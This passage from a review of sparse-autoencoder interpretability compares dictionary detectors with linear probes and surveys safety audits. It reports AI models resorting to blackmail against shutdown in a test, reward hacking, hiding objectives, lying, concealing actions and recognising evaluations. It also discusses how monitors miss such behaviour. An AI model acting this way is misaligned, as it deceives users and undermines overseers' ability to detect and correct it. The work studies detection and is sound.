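| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GoEmotions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The maximum was best on all six datasets they tested with this model, by 6 to 14 points over the next best method.

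### Why the strongest readings are the most reliable

Most tokens that belong to a concept don't have unusually high readings. In photographs labelled with materials and surfaces, at most about 40% of the tokens inside a labelled region had readings above the 98th percentile for tokens from images without the concept. But most images with the concept had at least one token above that level. For most concepts, detection worked best when the threshold admitted only the top 5–10% of the readings from labelled tokens, because lower thresholds admitted more noise than signal.

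Goldberg and colleagues explain this by attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens. They consider an attention head (one of several parallel units that do this) that looks for a concept's direction and also writes along it. If s_i is the reading at token i, the head changes it to

s_i + λ Σ α_ij s_j, summed over all tokens j

where the weight α_ij is proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j), and λ and γ are positive constants. A token that already has a strong reading gives more weight to other strong readings, so it gains more than a weak one does.

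For example, suppose that 98 of 100 tokens have a reading of 0, one has a reading of 1, and one has a reading of 2. With λ and γ both equal to 1, the readings become 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the lowest two values grows by 13%, and the gap between the highest two by 57%. If the head were applied many more times, attention would concentrate on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among tokens with high readings would fade, but real models have a limited number of layers.

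Goldberg and colleagues found heads of this kind for every concept in every model they studied. Disabling them reduced the gap between the strongest readings and the rest more than disabling random heads did. Their theory explains how an uneven distribution of readings becomes more uneven, but not how the unevenness arises.

SAE latents were an exception. They detected concepts competitively, but their performance depended little on the share of readings that the threshold admitted. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that SAE training already encourages sparse readings. A comparison that pools over tokens for the SAE but uses only the last token for the probe could therefore underestimate the probe.

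### An early advantage on translated text

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison from Anthropic, gave some support to dictionary detectors. The researchers trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, one using the latents of an SAE and another using the raw activations from the same layer. The training prompts were synthetic, and the researchers had added biology text to the SAE's training data.

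The latents did best on a test set that the researchers translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64. Their AUROC there was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw activations. On prompts written by people, the latents had no advantage, and with the larger of two models, Claude 3 Sonnet, the raw activations did slightly better. Bricken and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and call raw activations a strong baseline.

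The advantage on synthetic prompts depended on using maximum values. Before training the classifier, the researchers took the highest value of each latent anywhere in the prompt, and did the same for each number in the raw activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, doubt that the raw-activation version is a fair baseline. A latent's maximum shows how strongly its concept occurs anywhere in the text, but a single number in the activation mixes many features, so its maximum has no such meaning.

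They therefore built a probe that learns how to pool across tokens. One learned vector, q, sets the weight of each token, and another, v, measures the feature in the token's activation h. The output is the weighted average of vᵀh over all tokens.

On 60 datasets, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the last-token baselines 2.2% of the time, and SAE probes that used maxima over tokens beat them 19.6% of the time. This rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also pool over tokens, so much of the latents' apparent benefit may come from a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check whether a better probe would have matched the 0.96 on translated and encoded text, because they had no access to Anthropic's dataset.

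The same concern applies to a more favourable result they cite. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers on all of an SAE's latents beat probes on safety-related datasets, but pooled over tokens only for the SAE.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled examples

An SAE probe might be most likely to outperform a linear probe when the linear probe is hard to train well. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks. These ranged from simple ones, such as whether a phrase occurs in a text, to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically implies another.

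They used the last-token activations of Gemma-2-9B and public SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. For each task they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines used the raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

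With this many methods, the one that scores best on a given test set will do so partly by luck. The researchers therefore chose the method with the highest validation AUROC for each task, then measured its AUROC on the test data. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with the SAE probes added, so the difference in test AUROC measures how much an analyst would gain by having an SAE.

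With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected no benefit there, and went on to make the training data worse in three ways:

- They reduced the number of training examples, from 1,024 to as few as 2.
- They changed the share of positive examples, from 5% to 95%.
- They gave up to half the training examples the wrong label.

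The SAE probes did not improve the average in any of these conditions, although the procedure chose them for up to 40 datasets in some settings. In the condition with wrong labels, the validation data contained errors too, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes gives the selection procedure more chances to choose a method that did well on the validation data by luck. But they also found that the best SAE probe did worse than the best baseline in direct comparisons. They had looked at test scores to choose the SAEs and the number of latents, which slightly favoured the SAEs.

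Newer SAE designs did not clearly perform better. Across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a post about the work, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that lower reconstruction error may be a poor predictor of usefulness on tasks like these.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides similar evidence on the same 113 tasks. It compares an ordinary SAE with one trained with an extra term in its objective, meant to preserve what linear classifiers can read. The two had nearly equal reconstruction error and sparsity, and the new SAE was no better on the tasks with one, two or five latents. However, the experiment compared only one pair of SAEs, on the small model Pythia-160M. Choi and colleagues also found no clear gain on these tasks from the more consistent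 dictionaries described earlier.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A monitor has to work on inputs its designers did not foresee. Kantamneni and colleagues trained detectors on eight tasks and tested them on altered inputs, such as translated text or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

For example, a latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on French translations was 0.64. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The latent was mostly specific to English, which was not clear from its label.

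They also tested whether the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents. They used a language model to rank eight latents by relevance to each of three tasks, then removed the least relevant ones. On two tasks, using only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the altered inputs, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

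Translation therefore improved the SAE's relative performance in Anthropic's experiment but worsened it here. Anthropic's classifier could use all the latents, including any that respond to pathogens in Korean, and its SAE was trained on extra biology text. We can't tell whether either difference explains the results, because nobody has varied them one at a time.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more detailed test on one safety task, detecting whether a user's prompt had harmful intent. They used activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are text added to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as a word count.

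The training set had 4,046 prompts. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocuous requests that did not occur in training. The researchers expected a classifier on a few latents to do better on this set because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

The linear probe worked better than the dictionary detectors. It had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Classifiers on about 20 latents fitted the training set and did well on familiar test prompts, but were distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap with the probe.

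A near-perfect AUROC on 3,850 prompts does not show that the probe would work well when harmful prompts are rare. Even if all 3,850 had been harmless and none had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.08%. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, that rate would produce about eight false alarms for each true one.

The comparison also favours the probe somewhat more than it first appears, because Smith and colleagues had used the SAE to find accidental differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, then removed them from the data. Without that step, the linear probe might have learned those differences and generalised less well.

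Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research lower priority because of this experiment, negative results on other tasks, known faults such as absorption, and the shortage of convincing successes. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating unexplained behaviour.

### Detection with one latent

Dictionaries are appealing largely because one coefficient might be enough to detect a concept. *AxBench* (2025) tests this on 500 concepts, using passages with and without each one. It scores each passage by averaging its token readings.

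Three supervised methods, including a linear probe and a difference of means, performed best, with no significant difference between them. The sparse autoencoder did significantly worse when it used a given latent for each concept. Using labelled examples to select the latent brought it much closer to the best methods.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an average AUROC on Gemma-2-2B of 0.755 without this selection and 0.911 with it. Labels therefore improved detection considerably without any change to the dictionary. The same paper introduces a dictionary that divides activations into regions and selects one region for each concept in the same way. It scored 0.937 and took about a thousandth as many tokens to build as the SAE. Some of the shortfall in these comparisons may therefore come from how SAEs learn their components rather than from the use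 of a dictionary.

These scores also depend on using the mean. The results of Goldberg and colleagues suggest that using the maximum instead might have raised some of them and perhaps changed the ranking.

For images, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a wider gap. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, a linear classifier reached an F1 score of 0.998, compared with 0.897 for the best combination of top-k SAE latents and 0.752 for ReLU latents. The linear classifier had more supervision than the SAE combinations. The gap is also weak evidence because the linear classifier was scored on its training data, which a linear classifier with many inputs can fit almost perfectly even when it generalises poorly.

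### Does the probe win because the code has less information?

All these results are predictable from how SAEs work. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain information that the activation lacks, and it usually contains less because SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly. A reader's comment on the DeepMind post adds that latents are nearly linear, so a classifier on them can learn only some of the functions that a linear probe can.

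The first part is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because a linear probe can't use all the information in an activation. Take the earlier example of two features that share one dimension, h = z₁ − z₂, and suppose we want to know whether either feature is active. A linear probe has a single threshold on h, so it can recognise large positive values or large negative ones but not both. The two latents ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) contain the same information as h, but their sum is large in both cases, so a linear classifier on the latents can detect when either feature is active.

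The argument also depends on the lost information being relevant to the feature. Smith and colleagues tested this for harmful intent by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, Dz, instead of the activation. Any such probe is also a linear classifier on the full code z, since wᵀDz = (Dᵀw)ᵀz. The table shows how much the AUROC fell.

| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
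|---|---|---|---|
| Public SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction preserved almost all the information needed for familiar prompts but lost some that was needed for unfamiliar ones. Under the normal distributions assumed earlier, a fall from 0.999 to 0.951 would reduce the detection rate from about 98% to about 50% at a 1% false-alarm rate. An analyst who tested only familiar prompts would have missed this loss.

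The argument for using an SAE is that a classifier with a few meaningful inputs may generalise better than one with thousands of weights to fit, even if it has less information. The best example comes from a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. A classifier on a single latent has little capacity to learn mistakes in its training labels, and on the sentences that seemed mislabelled, it matched the majority vote more often than a classifier on 128 latents did, and much more often than logistic regression.

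Across all the sentences, though, the latent was about as accurate as logistic regression, so it must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones. SAE probes also did not improve average performance on the other datasets when the researchers added random label errors to them.

Choosing a few latents from a very large dictionary also requires data, because some latents will separate a handful of examples by chance. This may be one reason SAE probes did not do better when examples were scarce.

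A probe with few inputs can still use the wrong ones. Smith and colleagues point out that an accidental pattern may have its own latent, just as a real concept does. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have failed to learn those concepts. They think several of these explanations apply.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tests whether it helps classifiers to depend on a small number of concepts, wherever those concepts come from, and doesn't really test SAEs. He said that even a perfect dictionary might therefore not make sparse classifiers generalise better. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which to include or exclude. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is useful in itself, and that such a large gap suggests the SAE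 did not find the right concepts.

Both points seem reasonable. The experiment can't show that the dictionary is wrong, but an analyst who wants to detect harmful intent should still choose the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked latents in a way that resembles the test Marks prefers, but with a language model in place of a person, and the gains were small.

The main evidence that sparse codes can outperform probes on unfamiliar inputs is still the experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues on artificial activations, because the sparse codes' lead over the probe on Gemma was tiny.

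### Discovering unknown concepts and detecting known ones

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for the mixed record of SAEs. They argue that SAEs are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. In discovery, the concept is the answer to a question, such as what makes readers click on a headline. Three of the paper's five authors also wrote the theory of atomic features described earlier.

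In one of their examples, the researchers start with an SAE trained on vectors that represent headlines. They select the latents that best predict the number of clicks and have a language model describe each one. The descriptions become hypotheses, for example that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

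Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to how errors affect hypothesis generation and detection. A latent that missed half the surprising headlines would be a bad detector, but it would still suggest the right hypothesis. Once someone has a hypothesis about surprise, they can label headlines for surprise directly and stop using the latent.

The experiments in this section provide some support, because in all three of the main probing studies the researchers discovered something about their data through the SAE:

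- Bricken and colleagues found that their classifier treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless. They added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions, and almost all the results passed as harmless. The classifier on raw activations made the same mistake.
- Smith and colleagues found a latent for question marks that separated their two classes well. Only the harmless prompts contained questions.
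- Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for punctuation could distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people with an AUROC of 0.82. The generated texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space.

Linear probes can sometimes make the same discoveries as SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most to punctuation. Kantamneni and Engels say that the SAE was considerably easier to use, partly because its latents already had labels. They also doubt that the probe would reveal the second or third most important pattern. In Anthropic's experiment, phrases found through the raw activations, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", fooled the classifiers far less often than phrases found through the SAE. SAEs therefore do seem better for discovery, but the evidence is a few examples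 rather than a comparison across a hundred tasks.

Peng and colleagues' other claim, that SAEs work less well for known concepts, is true on average but has exceptions. The latents chosen with labels in *AxBench* were not far behind the best methods, and Anthropic's latents did better than linear probes on translated and encoded prompts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that results on known concepts are improving, and they do not rule out that SAEs will be useful there.

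Their distinction also leaves out the case where the analyst knows the concept but has no data that isolates it. Suppose every harmful prompt in the available data is in English and every harmless one is in French. A linear probe can't learn which difference matters. If the dictionary has separate latents for harm and for language, the analyst can use only the harm latent. Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from situations like this, where something prevents the analyst from collecting better examples. Someone who replied to him doubts that they will be common, since anyone prepared to put much work into interpretability could create the data with the same effort. That is probably true of harmful prompts, which people can write and label, but it is less clear for properties of a model's reasoning that do not show in its text.

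## What have fixed dictionaries shown about capabilities and behaviours in large models?

Some properties of a model, such as an intention to deceive or awareness of being tested, may not show in its text, so labelled examples of them are hard to collect. Researchers have looked in several large models for components that represent these properties, and have often edited the activations to check whether the components affect behaviour. They have rarely measured how often a component is inactive when the behaviour occurs.

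### Safety-related components in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

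To find latents relevant to safety, the researchers mostly ran several prompts about a topic and kept the latents that fired on all of them but not on contrasting prompts. For security flaws in code, they trained a linear classifier on the latents' values for a small set of secure and insecure programs. They found latents for backdoors, secrecy, flattery, scam emails and developing biological weapons, among others.

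They then tested whether a latent affects behaviour by clamping it, which means holding its coefficient at a chosen value whatever the input. The table gives these values as multiples of the highest coefficient they had observed for the latent.

| Latent | Clamped value | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in code | 5× | Wrote code with a buffer overflow |
| Secrecy | 5× | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
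| Flattery | 5× | Lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented a common phrase |
| Scam emails | 10× | Wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |
| Internal conflict | 2× | Admitted that it could not forget a word |

The last row comes from a test of untruthful replies. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, which its architecture doesn't allow, and it replied that it had. A latent for dilemmas and internal conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers increased this latent's activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. The researchers note that they might not have predicted this latent in advance, and a search of the labels for "deception" would probably have missed it.

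All the clamped values are higher than any the researchers had observed, so the experiments show what a component can do at an extreme value, but not how much it contributes at ordinary values. Still, difference vectors built from the same few examples mostly failed to change the behaviour as expected, even where clamping worked.

Templeton and colleagues used an AI model to rate how well a latent's description matched the texts on which it fired. For the latents they tested, the match was good when the latent fired strongly. They found it harder to measure how reliably a latent fires on text that matches its description. They also think their dictionaries may lack most of the model's features, and that the full set may be orders of magnitude larger.

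They warn against reading much into the existence of these latents, because there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". They add that their work doesn't show that any of the latents is useful for safety.

### Representation, action and capability

Following this warning, we can separate three claims that someone might make when a component for deception is active:

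- The concept is represented, so the activation contains information about deception.
- The model is acting on the concept, so it is deceiving someone and the component contributes to this.
- The model has the capability, so it could deceive someone successfully if it tried.

A high coefficient is evidence for the first claim only. Even if an experiment shows that the component affects the output, the effect may be the opposite of what its name suggests. For example, when a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the latent that contributed most to the word "cannot" in the model's refusal was one for drugs, theft, violence and abuse. An alarm set on that latent would have gone off even though the model refused the request.

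*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a cleaner example. The researchers gave a model sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They then asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the component for "France" from the earlier layers in the range where the lens is informative hardly affected the model's ability to name the implied country. But wrong answers became about five times as common when the model was asked for a different country, so it was evidently using the component to avoid saying "France".

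The size of a latent's coefficient is also a poor guide to its influence on the output. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer, compared with eight of the top ten ranked by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a list of the most active latents can omit many of those that most affect the answer.

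Showing that a model has a capability requires different evidence from showing that it represents a topic. A model can represent biological weapons after training on news stories about them and still be unable to help build one. The best evidence of a capability is what the model can produce. Clamping can provide some of this evidence, since a model that writes a working backdoor when someone clamps the backdoor latent must be able to write one. A failure to write one would show little, because clamping might have disrupted the model.

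### Recognising a test

The July 2026 paper on the Jacobian lens applies these ideas to newer models. Gurnee and colleagues read the lens while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a test of whether it would resort to blackmail. In the test, the model acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the assistant that day.

Before the model had written anything, "leverage" and the start of "blackmail" appeared in the readings when it reached the emails about the affair, and "survival" and "shutdown" appeared at the decommissioning announcement. But "fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, which suggests that the model recognised the situation as artificial.

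To test whether this recognition affected its behaviour, the researchers chose 28 tokens, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", that had ranked in the top 20 somewhere in six versions of the test. They removed the components for these tokens at every position in the layers where the lens is informative, and ran each version 30 times.

| | Unedited model | Components removed |
|---|---|---|
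| States in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The fall from 71% to 3% is partly expected from how the lens works, since removing the components for words such as "scenario" and "simulation" makes the model less likely to write those words. The blackmail attempts are stronger evidence, because none of the removed components represents honesty or restraint.

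How the removal had this effect is less clear. The model reasoned in writing before it acted, and without the edit this reasoning typically began with a statement that the scenario was a test of its ethics. The edit removed most of these statements, so the behaviour may have changed because they were missing rather than because of a change in the model's unwritten processing. Removing 28 unrelated components would also help show how much of the change came from general disruption.

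In most of the edited runs, the model still refused to blackmail anyone, on the grounds that it would be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model behaved well partly, but not only, because it recognised the test.

### The same word can describe different things

In five further cases from audits of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the researchers read the lens but didn't use ablation to test its effect. In one, an auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. "Fake", "injection" and "fraud" dominated the readings, and the model ignored the results in its reply. In another, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one, and "fake" was again prominent in the readings.

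The word referred to someone else's deception in the first case and to the model's own in the second. "Fictional" is also ambiguous, because it appeared when a model was playing a character as well as during tests. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens lists concepts without showing how they relate, so an analyst still has to read the text to find out what a word refers to.

A reading can also have an innocent source. In one case, Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one and didn't tell the user. "Hiding" appeared in the readings before the tool had returned the wrong answer. The researchers attribute the early reading to the instructions, which described tool calls as private.

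These cases show that the lens can help explain behaviour an auditor has already noticed. To use the same words as a warning sign, we would also need to know how often they appear in harmless transcripts, which these cases can't show.

### Two models trained to misbehave

Researchers can test a detector more directly on a model deliberately trained to misbehave, because they know what the detector should find. Gurnee and colleagues used a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks. It was trained first on documents describing ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally with safety training. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated often and also misbehaved in other ways. Safety training removed the misbehaviour from ordinary chat but not from longer coding tasks.

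The researchers gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to the model at each stage of training and to a version without any of this training. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the top ten lens tokens at the start of the response. The version without this training had almost none. The count was already high after training on the documents alone, rose with reinforcement learning, and fell somewhat with safety training but remained high.

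The first-stage result was measured after the model was trained on documents about cheating but before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. The measurement may therefore partly reflect what the model learned about itself from the documents, and not only a disposition to cheat.

The signal was strongest when the researchers forced the response to begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. It was weaker when they averaged over the first twenty tokens of a response generated without a forced opening. On prompts unrelated to coding, there was no signal in any version.

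Marks and colleagues trained the second model for a 2025 study on auditing. They taught it that reward models, the systems that score responses during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. They then tested whether teams of auditors could discover this hidden objective.

Gurnee and colleagues checked whether "reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 lens tokens at the start of a response. Both appeared consistently in the trained model, even for neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and neither ever appeared in a comparison model without the objective. The older logit lens found neither word in the trained model, so an auditor relying on it would have missed this sign of the objective.

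Someone who didn't know the objective would have had more difficulty interpreting the readings. The two words were mixed with expected ones such as "assistant" and "chat", and the readings don't show which biases the model exploits. The comparison model makes the difference obvious, but an auditor of a new model may have no similar model to compare it with. The researchers also don't report removing these components to see whether the behaviour changes, so the results for both models are stronger evidence of what the models represent than of what causes their behaviour.

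### A persona that predicts misbehaviour in GPT-4o

When developers train a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, it can start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer. They trained the SAE on text from the model's original training data, then kept it fixed and compared models before and after the bad training:

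1. They ran 44 test prompts through both models and computed how much the average value of each latent had changed.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most.
3. They added each of these components to the activations of the original model, and kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers without making too many answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts on which these ten fired most strongly.

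The component with the greatest effect activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. This is better causal evidence than the clamping experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, because the researchers tested the component in both directions and used only edit strengths that kept the text mostly coherent.

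The change in this one latent separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, even with data from a single prompt. The method classifies models rather than texts. The latent also fires on fictional villains and on some prompts that try to make a model misbehave by assigning it a persona, so a high value on one input is weak evidence that a model is misaligned. Giving two models the same prompts removes most of this ambiguity, because the prompts can't explain a difference in the latent's activation.

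*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adopts the method and adds a control. For each misaligned model, it also trains an aligned one on harmless data from the same domain, which helps distinguish misalignment from changes caused only by the subject matter. It ranks latents by how much they change and keeps the 200 that increase most and the 200 that decrease most.

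### An early warning or a false alarm?

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona latent became substantially more active, but the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

The researchers see this as a possible early warning. But each mixture produced a separate model, so the result doesn't show that the latent rises before a given model starts to misbehave. If a model trained on 5% bad data would never misbehave, its high reading would be a false alarm. Another result supports the researchers' interpretation. A model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks also scored 0% on the test but had a raised latent, and a broader evaluation found that it had become more deceptive.

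A single component did not capture every kind of misbehaviour. Adding the toxic persona component made the model recommend illegal actions more often but didn't make it less accurate, whereas adding a component for sarcasm and satire did reduce its accuracy. An analyst who monitors only the toxic persona could miss a model that has mainly become inaccurate.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that brought it out, and used training too short to change the model's representations much. When they measured the change on the training data instead of the test prompts in the first step, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. However, they needed the test prompts to find out which latents affected behaviour.

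### Lies that the deception latents missed

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) started with latents that already had labels related to deception. They put models into an invented party game at the point where the other players ask which side the model is on, and where lying makes it easier to win. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

One study examined latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, while a model was lying. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate in most cases. Only the latent labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably.

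The researchers then tried to prevent the lies by editing Llama 3.3 70B with another SAE. They tested over 100 latents related to deception, and lowering them to the minimum never made the model tell the truth. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it could control at least some topics.

These results are consistent with the distinction between knowing about lies and lying. The labels probably come from texts about deception, whereas a player who falsely claims to be on the other side isn't writing about deception. The latent for secrecy also resembles the case of the "forgotten" word in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the informative latent had an unexpected label.

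This evidence is preliminary. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and lying is a normal move in this kind of game, so a model may represent it as play rather than dishonesty. The researchers also chose latents by their labels rather than by using labelled examples of lies. Selecting latents with labelled examples improved detection considerably in the comparisons described earlier, so the failure may be due more to the latents' labels than to the dictionary.

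In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama models 149 prompts that tempted them to trade on inside information. They ignored the labels and compared all the latents in responses that made the trade with those in refusals. Plots of the latents showed two fairly distinct groups. But the latents that differed most were about securities regulation, financial transactions, code for executing trades, and quantities in structured data. These latents may distinguish text about making a trade from text that declines to make one, without representing dishonesty. The researchers present plots rather than a detector's accuracy on new prompts.

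### When the auditor does not know what to look for

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) tested whether dictionary readings help uncover an unknown behaviour. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then made ten guesses about each model's behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time.

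| Extra tool | Audits in which a guess was correct |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Imitations of the user's next message, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Responses with a forced beginning, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering with an honesty vector | 22.3% |

The SAE tool gave the agent the 50 most active latents at selected positions in 50 general prompts. Neither this tool nor the logit lens helped much on any type of model. The three best tools in the table don't read activations.

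The latents may still have contained evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent didn't use, because it either rarely called the tool or couldn't separate the evidence from noise. A model may also not represent a secret loyalty when it processes a general prompt. An analyst who knows the behaviour can choose prompts that bring it out, so the experiment is a harder test than detecting a known feature.

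AuditBench found that models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. Tools that read activations helped mainly with the models trained on documents. This matters for interpreting the Jacobian lens results because the cheating model in that study began its training with such documents. A behaviour that arises without anyone describing it to the model could be harder to find.

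### What the developers' own evaluations report

According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on capabilities and safety published with the model, the 2025 release was the first for which the company's evaluations included tools from mechanistic interpretability. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists three methods: SAE latents; attribution graphs, which trace how latents affect one another and the output; and activation oracles, which use models to describe activations in words and don't need a dictionary.

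In the blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model can often distinguish evaluations from real use without saying so. Anthropic based this conclusion on "internal and external analysis", but it is unclear from that phrase how much of the evidence came from SAE latents.

Anthropic also used SAE latents on Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in its *System Card* (April 2026). *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. The researchers used gradients to find latents that influenced the output, including some labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". According to *Section 4b*, another summary in the same set, an automated system also sampled transcripts during training and used latents for reward hacking, deception, evaluation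 awareness and distress to flag them.

Of these cases, this may be the closest to routine monitoring with a fixed dictionary. However, the SAE came from a single snapshot of the model, and the model kept changing as training continued. Wang and colleagues warned that standard SAEs may not be suitable when training is long enough to alter the representations substantially.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes the behaviour of some early versions of Mythos, one of which posted internal code publicly against the user's wishes. Anthropic found latents for concealment and strategic manipulation in these versions. The actions were already visible, so the latents mainly add evidence about whether the model represented those actions as something to conceal.

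TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reports that researchers found hidden awareness of being evaluated in 7.6% of interactions. If this is the share that a detector flagged, the true rate could be quite different. If the detector caught half the real cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 15%. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the other interactions, the true rate would be about 6%.

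Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* states that interpretability analyses indicate that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. This would mean that the model represents the wrongness of an action we can already see, but it doesn't show whether that representation makes the action more or less likely.

### Why silence is weak evidence of absence

A detector's failure to fire is informative only if the detector usually fires when the property is present. Suppose 10% of a model's statements are lies, and a component fires on 30% of the lies and 1% of the honest statements. The chance that a statement is a lie rises from 10% to 77% if the component fires, but falls only to 7% if it doesn't. If the component fired on 95% of the lies, the chance would fall to about 0.6% when it didn't fire.

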